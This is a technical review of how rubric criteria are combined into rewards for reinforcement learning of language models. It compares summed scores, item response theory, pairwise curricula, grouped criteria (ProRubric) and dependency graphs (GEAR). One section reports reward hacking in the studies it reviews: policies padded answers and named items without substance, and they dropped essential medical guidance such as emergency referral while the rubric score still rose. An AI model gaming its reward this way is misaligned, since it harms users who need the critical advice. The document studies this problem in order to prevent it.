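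How often this happens depends on the judge. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) collected three independent verdicts on each response-criterion pair and found that a verdict differed from the consensus 1.27% of the time on average. At that rate, if errors occur at random, about 87% of groups with 160 verdicts contain at least one error, so most groups that should be tied would not be.

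In this example, the all-or-nothing reward is much less likely to give a flawed response undeserved credit. A response that misses two criteria earns credit only if the judge wrongly passes both and makes no mistake on the other 18, which would happen in about one group in a thousand. However, at the same error rate, the judge would wrongly fail at least one criterion in 23% of perfect responses, and each of those would score 0.

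Groups that deserve an exact tie are an extreme case, but the same problem exists in a milder form whenever the responses are similar. Let $m$ be the number of criteria, $p_j$ the policy's true pass rate on criterion $j$, and $e$ the probability that the judge reverses a verdict. If criteria and errors are all independent, the variance of the fractional reward $r$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\frac{1}{m^2}\Big[(1-2e)^2\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j(1-p_j)+m\,e(1-e)\Big]$$

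The sum comes from real differences between responses, and the last term comes from judge errors. A criterion that the policy always or never meets adds nothing to the sum but still adds to the last term.

With 20 criteria at a 70% pass rate and a judge error rate of 1.27%, judge errors account for only 6% of the variance in reward. If the policy's responses agree on 16 of the criteria and meet each of the other four 90% of the time, errors account for 42% of the variance. That share rises to 76% if the judge errs on 5% of verdicts. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group of responses to the same spread, so a group that differs mostly through judge errors influences the policy as much as one with real differences.

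The case with 16 settled criteria is realistic. Yazdani and colleagues found that 52.3% to 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every response in a group.

These calculations treat errors as random and evenly spread, whereas borderline criteria probably attract most of them. The 1.27% figure also measures only how consistent the judge is with itself. Agreement with people can be much worse. Mehta and colleagues cite results from AdvancedIF, a benchmark from Meta with expert rubrics for more than 1,600 prompts, where an ordinary model judge reached an F1 score of 0.515 against human verdicts and a judge trained for the task reached 0.728. (F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds, and a perfect judge scores 1.)

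Some consistent judge errors do no harm in training. If the judge wrongly passes a criterion for all eight responses, the mistake raises every reward equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. Leniency does affect training if it depends on something that varies within the group, such as length or a confident tone.

### Training on the fraction of criteria met

Mehta and colleagues tested the dense reward by training Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts from ComplexConstraints, mostly business writing, scheduling and other planning tasks. Each prompt had 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, with a median of 19. GPT-5-mini acted as the judge, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

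On held-out prompts from the same collection, the policy's average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. An untrained Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, roughly 60 times as many as the policy, scored 73.9%. The policy also improved on two benchmarks not used in training, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations.

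The benchmark results are more informative than the held-out score, which uses the same measure as the training reward. The AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge figures are shares of tasks passed, so training on partial credit appears to have increased complete success too, at least on these tasks. The largest gain was on the MultiChallenge questions about following an earlier instruction throughout a conversation, where the score rose from 23.6% to 45.7% even though every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt uses the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over several messages.

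All of these figures come from one training run with one random seed and no sparse-reward control. The run shows that a policy can learn from the fractional reward on expert rubrics, but not that it learns more than it would from an all-or-nothing reward on the same prompts. RIFL, the AdvancedIF team's own training method, gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, but comparing the two results doesn't settle the question because the projects used different starting models, prompts and training pipelines.

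A control with a sparse, all-or-nothing reward would have had trouble learning at first. At a pass rate of 57.9% per criterion, a response would meet all 19 criteria, if they were independent, about three times in 100,000. Some prompts had only ten criteria and were presumably easier, so the policy might have learned something from those and nothing from most of the others. A more informative control might start with the fractional reward and switch to all-or-nothing once full passes became common.

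Mehta and colleagues also argue that a dense rubric gives the policy detailed feedback about which requirements it missed. But the policy receives only the fraction, so a response that misses criteria 3 and 7 gets the same reward as one that misses criteria 12 and 18. In the independent example with a 90% pass rate, about a fifth of all pairs of responses tie in this way. Several newer methods try to make better use of the individual verdicts.

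### Moving weight to criteria the policy can learn

A criterion affects a GRPO update only if the responses in a group differ on it. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of response $i$ under a weighted sum is proportional to

$$\sum_{j}w_j\,(c_{ij}-\bar{c}_j)$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ and $\bar{c}_j$ is the group's average verdict on it. If all eight responses meet a criterion, or all eight miss it, the bracket is zero for every response, and the criterion's weight makes no difference. An essential criterion with a weight of 10 can therefore have less influence on an update than an optional one with a weight of 1.

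Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that this mismatch is common. Many of the important criteria in their runs were ones the policy either already met or could not yet meet, and the criteria that separated the responses did not necessarily have the largest human weights. Their method, POW3R, changes the weights during training to emphasise criteria on which the policy's current responses differ. The original human weights remain the standard for evaluating the policy.

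Since unanimous criteria drop out, changing the weights within a group can only alter the balance among the criteria on which the responses differ. Suppose a method weights each criterion by the variance of its verdicts. A criterion that four of eight responses meet has a variance of 0.25, and one that a single response meets has a variance of 0.11, so the evenly split criterion would get more than twice the weight. This probably reduces noise, because a lone dissenting verdict is often a mistake. But a lone pass can also be the policy's first success on a hard criterion, and the weighting would reduce the credit for it. Reweighting doesn't help in a group that should have tied completely, because the mistaken verdict is the only difference left.

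Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with ordinary GRPO on three starting models and two datasets, one text-only and one multimodal. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, which covered both the average rubric reward and the share of prompts on which the response met every required criterion. It also reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. This speed-up fits the idea that fixed weights leave part of the training signal unused.

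A count of wins doesn't measure their size, but Yazdani and colleagues later ran POW3R as a baseline on Qwen3.5-4B, where it raised the average share of criteria met by 0.9 points over ordinary GRPO. DIVA, a related method that weights criteria by how much their scores vary across responses, ended 0.7 points below ordinary GRPO on the weighted score. Giving more weight to criteria on which responses differ therefore doesn't reliably help by itself, although each result comes from a single training run.

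### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a method they call Rubric Response Theory. It is based on item response theory, a statistical approach that exam designers use to estimate a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Rubric Response Theory treats each criterion as an exam question and each response as a student.

The model assumes that every response has a single underlying quality $z_i$. Criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. The probability that response $i$ meets the criterion is

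$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts the difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and training updates the network with the latest verdicts. The reward is the value of $z_i$ that best explains the response's whole pattern of verdicts, given a normal prior that pulls estimates towards zero:

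$$\hat{z}_i=\arg\max_z\ \sum_j\big[c_{ij}\log P_{ij}+(1-c_{ij})\log(1-P_{ij})\big]-\frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ takes its value at quality $z$, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the prior.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all have discriminations of 1, and the prior variance is 1. A response that misses only the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.34, while one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. A fractional reward would give both 0.67. The second response's estimate is lower because a good response should rarely miss an easy criterion.

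Yazdani and colleagues found that the method broke 83.3% of ties between responses that met the same number of criteria on a medical dataset, and 39.3% on a science dataset, even with discrimination held equal for all criteria. With a logistic curve instead of the normal one, it would have broken none of them, because it would rank responses only by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they meet.

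Breaking a tie is useful only if the resulting order is right. If a group contained only the two kinds of response in the example, GRPO would enlarge the 0.09 gap between them, just as it enlarges a judge's mistake. The order depends on the assumption that all criteria measure one quality, which fits a factual medical answer better than a task where, say, brevity conflicts with completeness. It also depends on the predicted difficulties, which correlated with the observed ones at only 0.38 to 0.48.

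Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted judge verdicts and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from clean verdicts. At 20% corruption, their method did better than the plain fraction by 1.3 to 5.1 points when the errors fell on particular criteria. The fraction did better by 0.8 to 1.2 points when errors fell evenly on all criteria, or when the judge's leniency depended on response length. Length-dependent leniency is a well-known fault of model judges, so the method does not protect against noise in general.

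In training, the method's benefit depended on the policy. Yazdani and colleagues used four datasets, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. On Qwen3.5-4B, the average share of criteria met was 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO and 0.8 points higher than with POW3R. Compared with GRPO, it was 0.2 points lower on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain could partly reflect chance. The gain on Qwen3.5-4B was largest on harder criteria, reaching 2.8 to 5.6 points over GRPO in every difficulty band from medium up on the medical and science datasets.

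The effect on length was more consistent. The median response was shorter than with ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy. Averaged over the datasets, the reduction ranged from 10.6% to 47.9% across policies. Scores stayed about level or improved, so the policies met about as many criteria or more with less text. It is unclear why responses got shorter, because meeting one more criterion always raises the reward under both methods.

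The same model can reduce the number of criteria that need judging. A verdict is most informative when the response's quality is close to the criterion's difficulty, because the outcome is then hard to predict. Yazdani and colleagues used this to choose which criteria to judge, updating the estimated qualities after each verdict. With half the criteria judged, the policy's average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging, and each training step took 23.5% to 28.7% less time on the medical and science datasets. Ordinary GRPO with a random half of the criteria lost 2.3 points.

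### Comparing responses on one criterion at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that merging judgements on many criteria into one number makes it hard for the policy to learn which change in its behaviour earned the reward. They also argue that the policy can learn to exploit a rubric that stays fixed.

If a reward sums 20 equally weighted criteria that vary independently and by the same amount, each criterion accounts for 5% of the reward's variance. A policy that happens to improve on one criterion will often still score below average because of the other 19. A judge's overall rating based on the whole rubric has a similar problem.

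Their method introduces criteria one at a time. The judge, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, sees two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better on a single criterion. A response's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins against the other $G-1$ responses in its group:

$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}y_{i\succ j}^{(m)}$$

where $y_{i\succ j}^{(m)}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ on criterion $m$, and 0 otherwise. Every 100 training steps, the method adds a new criterion. The newest gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

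Suppose the newest of five active criteria gets half of the weight and the other four split the rest equally. If the criteria vary equally and independently, the newest accounts for 80% of the variance in the reward, compared with 20% under equal weights. The policy can therefore learn the new criterion quickly. The other four together account for only 20%, which may not be enough to stop the policy from getting worse on them.

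Pairwise comparison also makes the reward very dense. Eight responses might all meet a criterion and tie on yes-or-no verdicts, but the judge still has to choose a winner in each of the 28 pairs. If the responses are equally good and the judge chooses at random, the standard deviation of the win rates is typically about 0.19, more than half of the 0.33 that a perfect ranking would produce. Motwani and colleagues use the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids magnifying these random differences but doesn't remove them. Scoring eight responses on a 20-criterion rubric would also take 560 comparisons, instead of 160 yes-or-no verdicts.

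Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and compared their curriculum method with RaR, in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one absolute score. With RaR, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model levelled off early. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the RaR policy beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time, and the curriculum policy beat it 73.9% of the time. Human readers preferred the curriculum policy's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The learning curves for both methods average five seeds, more than most rubric studies use.

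The curriculum policy scored only slightly higher than the RaR policy on another writing benchmark, LechMazur (80.9 versus 80.3). FictionBench compares stories in pairs, much as the curriculum's training judge did, which may favour a policy trained that way. The curriculum also differs from RaR in that its judge compares responses instead of scoring them, the judge evaluates one criterion at a time, and the criteria are introduced in stages. The advantage on FictionBench therefore can't be attributed to less dilution alone.

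## How summed criteria let easy points replace essential ones

A weighted sum can favour the wrong response even when every verdict is correct, because points from one criterion can make up for points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, and one of its training rubrics shows how easily it happens. A user asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, has a weight of 8, and describing whiplash or neck strain as a common injury has a weight of 7.

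Suppose two responses are identical except that one lists the warning signs, while the other repeats the user's statement and mentions whiplash. The warning signs earn 10 points and the easier additions earn 15. GRPO would therefore give the second response a higher advantage, even though it doesn't tell the user when to seek emergency help.

Training makes this worse because some criteria are much easier to learn than others. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$ and all weights are positive, the expected reward and the value of a small improvement on that criterion are

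$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In a summed reward, how much a criterion counts depends only on its weight. If the weights are equal, a policy that becomes ten percentage points more likely to remind the user to drink water raises its expected reward as much as one that becomes ten points more likely to make the right triage decision. The reminder needs no clinical reasoning, so the policy can learn it sooner. GRPO adds to the imbalance because a decision that every response in a group gets wrong doesn't affect the update, while easy additions that only some of the responses contain still do.

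These values assume a perfect judge. With a real judge, each criterion's reward gain can also make compensation easier or harder. Fan and colleagues looked at pairs in which one response truly met more criteria than the other. The summed scores ranked 99.00% of the pairs correctly when the differences in gain favoured the better response, but only 86.44% when they favoured the worse one. Compensation is therefore a particular risk when the judge scores the easy criteria most decisively.

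### Rising coverage and falling appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether policies exploit compensation by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and rubrics from Li and colleagues' RubricHub dataset. Doubao-mini judged every criterion, and the weighted sum of its verdicts was the reward. Training ran for 300 steps with eight responses per prompt and was repeated with three seeds.

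The team then scored the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria, neither of which it had used in training. Coverage, the ordinary HealthBench score, uses criteria specific to each conversation, so it has much the same form as the training reward. Appropriateness uses only the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026), a paper on evaluating health assistants, describes these as criteria on which a panel of physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice.

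Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 (24.3 to 28.4 across seeds). Appropriateness also fell in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the team repeated the smaller runs and saved intermediate versions, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Over the full course of training, the average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

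One test prompt is "My baby has a fever." Two physician-written criteria apply. One requires advice that is urgent enough without being alarmist, with an emergency referral that the parent can't miss in a long text. Under the other, the response must either request the necessary details about the baby or explain what to do in each likely situation. The trained policy wrote a 10,890-character response that met neither criterion.

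The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced these scores. On HealthBench responses that physicians had also graded, it reached a balanced F1 score of 0.62 against the physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. This weakness matters because training made the answers much longer. Scores from two other judges changed in the same direction but by different amounts. Appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same model family as the training judge.

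Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them in 65.7% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found the same reversal earlier and attributed it to errors not listed in the rubrics.

### Measuring the incentive before training

The team also measured the incentive without training a policy. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts to mirror what trained policies do, and recorded the change in summed reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a concrete item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Naming only a general topic changed the reward by −0.4, so the judge did require something specific. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3, because no criterion forbade this.

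Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points. A paraphrase that kept the meaning raised it by 1.1, so changes of about one point are probably noise. If the effects are additive, an answer could drop its most important advice, name one extra item and still gain about six points.

Like empty mentions, correct and relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the reward, by 22.7 points. Since points come only from meeting criteria, the judge presumably counted this material towards criteria written for something else. Some of the incentive to add material therefore seems to come from lenient judging and would remain if the verdicts were combined differently.

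### Grouping criteria that must hold together

The team's remedy, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical consultation. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigns every criterion to one dimension and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names conditions under which the response fails the dimension regardless of what else it contains. A dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. For the car accident prompt, the result was:

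| Dimension | Weight | The response fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | omits urgent medical evaluation, omits advice not to eat or drink, or presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless causes, doesn't explain how the two pains could be linked, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | doesn't outline the tests or omits CT scans of both areas |
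| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon or ends without a safety summary |

Let $q_i$ equal 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a penalty item, complying means avoiding the error. Let $C_k$ be the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $W_k$ their total absolute weight and $K$ the number of dimensions. The verdict $v_k$ on a dimension and the reward are

$$v_k=\prod_{i\in C_k}q_i,\qquad R_{\text{dim}}=\frac{W_1v_1+\dots+W_Kv_K}{W_1+\dots+W_K}$$

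The product is 1 only if the response complies with every criterion in the dimension. If compliance with each criterion is independent, the value of improving on criterion $i$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{dim}}]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W_1+\dots+W_K}\prod_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

Suppose a dimension has a quarter of the total weight, split equally among four criteria. Under a plain sum, a policy that goes from never meeting one criterion to always meeting it gains 0.0625 in expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 0.031 if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, 0.18 if it meets each 90% of the time, and 0.25 if it always meets them. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for meeting an easy criterion when the policy often misses the others in its dimension, and increases the reward for meeting the last one needed to complete a dimension.

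However, the strict grouping formula treats essential and trivial criteria alike, so a small omission can cancel the credit for the most important decision. In the car accident rubric, a response that correctly tells the user to go to hospital earns nothing for the emergency dimension if it doesn't also say that the user shouldn't eat or drink.

Points in one dimension can also still make up for failure in another. A response that fails the emergency dimension but meets the other three scores 174 out of 233, or 0.75. One that handles the emergency well and communicates clearly, but fails on causes and tests, scores 0.34. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* by setting the whole reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion.

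The team repeated its edits under the new rewards. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording changed the effect of naming an item from +7.3 points to −0.3. Under ProRubric, adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2. Many of the untrained model's answers probably failed the relevant dimension already, so removing the recommendation could not lower their reward further.

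### Which changes restore appropriateness

ProRubric changes the wording, the grouping and the failure conditions at once. To separate their effects, the team trained more versions of Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts. The scores below come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and are averages over three seeds, except for the untrained model's.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
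|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per dimension | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
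| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Summed criteria, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Summed criteria, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost points (8.9 of 28.1). This is the best evidence that summing itself does harm, because the wording of the criteria didn't change. The simplest alternative is implicit aggregation, which asks the judge for one overall score and performed best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. It did at least as well as ProRubric without any grouping or rewriting. At 8 billion parameters, implicit aggregation reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the plain sum 29.5.

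These comparisons also change the judge's task. In the summed runs, the judge returned a verdict on every criterion. In the grouped runs, it decided whether each group held as a whole, and judges often pass compound criteria that a response only partly meets. A group verdict may therefore work more like an overall impression than a strict product of the individual verdicts. The team did not try multiplying the original verdicts in code, which would have changed only the aggregation.

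The results with partial credit give further reason to doubt that strict conjunction is needed. With four levels of credit per dimension, appropriateness was 36.3, well within the variation between seeds. Removing failure clauses had a modest effect, lowering appropriateness by 0.9 to 4.0 points on every seed. However, the team deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording, so some failure conditions probably remained.

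Giving essential criteria more weight didn't help. The team tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate items zero weight, and gave needless tests a negative weight. If the original weights were roughly equal, this raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight from about 14% to 38%. Appropriateness was still only 25.3. Too little weight on the essential decision is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem. The policy could still earn points by adding material, whether or not it made the right decision.

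Length alone doesn't explain the loss either. Halving the response limit made the summed policy's answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and scored almost ten points higher. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule out harm from excess length.

The team attributes the remaining gap between ProRubric and the untrained model to compensation between dimensions, but the single-dimension variant makes this doubtful. Its appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as ProRubric's, even though it had no other dimension from which to recover points. Frequent ties probably weakened the variant's learning and may explain its lower coverage, but its answers still grew to three times their original length, so something other than compensation seems to reward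 the extra material.

Adding one criterion, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under every aggregation method without reducing coverage. The criterion had the weight of an average ProRubric dimension. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the plain sum, 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with implicit aggregation. The gain with the plain sum was 8.2 points, almost as much as from regrouping all the other criteria. The comparison favours the added criterion because it covers much the same qualities as the appropriateness measure. The judge also applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed the criterion and found 52% of the failures unwarranted.

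DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored all of these policies below the untrained model on appropriateness. A penalty for drifting from the starting model brought ProRubric closer to that model's score. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, keeping nearly half of its coverage gain. The plain sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage with the same penalty. With the strongest penalty, ProRubric's appropriateness rose to 53.6, but its coverage fell to 28.4, so the policy had learned little.

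Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate finished answers, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage. Each answer it imitated had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so choosing answers with a rubric doesn't necessarily lower appropriateness, though the quality of the candidates may also have helped. The larger fine-tuned model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, whereas training with either summed criteria or ProRubric raised the score by about seven.

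### Where the plain sum does less harm

The team ran the same comparison in science, general dialogue and writing. For these tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness with four general criteria: whether the response puts the main request first, adapts to the user's context, avoids redundant material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows averages over three seeds on 200 prompts per domain. Its last two columns show how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the summed reward.

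| Domain | Change with summed criteria | Change with ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The science criteria require substantive work, such as deriving a threshold energy, so just naming an item earns no points. Adding real material earns points, and the policy's answers became more complete but less focused. Judging them worse is partly a matter of preference. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's science answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90.3% of decided pairs.

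Regrouping the criteria verbatim also did little in science. Neither that, nor scoring the list as a whole, nor rewriting each criterion separately recovered more than 3.2 points. ProRubric, which both regroups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 10.0 points on the same seed as the best of these results and averaged 7.5 over three seeds. Since only the combination made much difference, the science results don't support blaming the sum alone.

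The results for writing are harder to reconcile with the theory. Unrequested material earned almost as much credit there as in medicine, but training on summed criteria improved the answers, and both rubric-free judges strongly preferred them. The team suggests that writing policies may work new material into the text better than medical policies do, but doesn't claim that this explains the result. These runs also can't separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric, because the science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, with graded weights and some penalties, while the others average 27 to 32 positive criteria.

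ProRubric averaged slightly higher than summed criteria across seven benchmarks, scoring 46.9 against 45.6 at 4 billion parameters and 52.2 against 50.4 at 8 billion. It did worse on ResearchQA, which tests how much of a research topic an answer covers. Grouping criteria lowers the reward for long lists of loosely related facts, which is a disadvantage when the user wants such a list.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

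Some criteria mean little unless the response also meets another one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose potassium level is 3.9 mmol/L. One criterion requires the response to explain that this level is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause of the symptoms. A response that calls the level dangerously low but later reaches the right conclusion contradicts itself, yet a plain sum still gives it full credit for the conclusion.

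Lv and colleagues call this false credit propagation. It can happen even when the judge is right about each criterion. It also applies to penalties. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the response gives medical advice.

Their method, GEAR, represents these dependencies as a graph. Before training, Qwen3-8B reads the prompt and rubric and decides which criteria depend on which others. A link can be a weak prerequisite, a strong prerequisite or an activation condition, which determines whether another criterion applies at all. If $p_i$ is the judge's estimated probability that criterion $i$ holds, GEAR replaces it with

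$$\hat{q}_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big[\hat{q}_j+(1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria that criterion $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. That share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. The reward is still a weighted sum, but of the adjusted probabilities.

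In the potassium example, the correct explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion. Suppose the judge gives the explanation a probability of 0.1 and the conclusion 0.9. GEAR reduces the conclusion's score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25. If the explanation had a probability of 0.9, the conclusion would score 0.83.

Lv and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on medical, writing and legal prompts, with three seeds per condition. They compared GEAR with the plain sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. These are the average rubric scores over the three benchmarks, as graded by Qwen3-32B:

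| Policy | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. It magnifies the judge's errors, because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite can remove the credit for several correct criteria. So multiplying atomic verdicts in code, the control missing from the ProRubric study, may not work well as a training reward either. Making GEAR's suppression much stronger also lowered the Qwen average, from 72.6 to 68.0.

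GEAR's gain depends on the specific links it uses. On the medical benchmark, it scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 55.8 when its links were randomly rearranged. Human annotators accepted 91.7% of 180 sampled links, but this check could not reveal links the model had missed.

GEAR removed 96.5% of the credit and penalties that failed dependencies should have blocked. Even a failed strong prerequisite leaves 20% of the credit, so most of the reduction must have come from activation conditions or from criteria with several failed dependencies. GEAR also removed a lot of valid credit. Where the judge considered both a criterion and its prerequisite met, GEAR kept only 27% of the criterion's score on average, and hard gating kept 19%. On 300 cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% and hard gating kept 23%.

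A simpler option, which needs no graph, is to write the dependency into the criterion. The potassium criterion could require the response to explain correctly that the level is normal and then conclude that low potassium is an unlikely cause. With criteria worded this way and a plain sum, the average score over both policies rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3. However, each rewritten criterion combines several requirements, and the judge may overlook one.

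All these averages are rubric scores, so they are closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness. A blind comparison of 250 pairs gives better evidence of quality. In it, people preferred GEAR's responses to the plain sum's in 72.9% of decided cases. But they judged how well the responses fitted the rubric, and Lv and colleagues did not compare the trained policies with the untrained models. Their results therefore don't show whether GEAR prevents the fall in appropriateness that the ProRubric team found.

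## How many criteria to give each prompt

The number of criteria in a rubric often depends more on who or what wrote it than on the task. *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, reports the average number of criteria per prompt for four sets of prompts. Expert-written rubrics averaged 7.4 on one set and 30.5 on another. One generator averaged between 19.5 and 22.1 on every set, and another between 7.9 and 11.8.

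Adding criteria can change how much of the task the rubric covers, how much of the reward depends on each criterion, and how many verdicts the judge has to give. In the bicarbonate example, cutting the seven criteria to the two essential ones gives the judge less to check and raises the dose's share of the reward from 19% to 50%, but it also removes the criterion for warning about overcorrection. The overdose (Response B) still scores at least as high as the short safe answer (Response C). With all seven criteria, B scores 0.51 and C scores 0.49. With only the essential two, both score 0.50, because B meets only the formula criterion and C only the dose criterion.

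A longer rubric doesn't necessarily cover more. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Three concern the upper age limit, and one of those requires a separate section with that title. Another requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, although a different criterion requires a brief answer. Yang and colleagues grouped the 16 criteria by similarity of wording and got five groups.

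The share of reward per criterion also matters less in GRPO than it seems to. With $m$ equally weighted criteria that a policy meets independently with probability $p$, meeting one more raises the reward by $1/m$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward gives the approximate effect on the advantage:

$$\Delta\hat{A}\approx\frac{1/m}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}$$

At a pass rate of 70%, passing one more criterion raises the advantage by 0.82 with 7 criteria, 0.49 with 20 and 0.31 with 50. Going from 7 to 50 criteria cuts each criterion's share of the reward by a factor of about seven, but its effect on the advantage by a factor of less than three.

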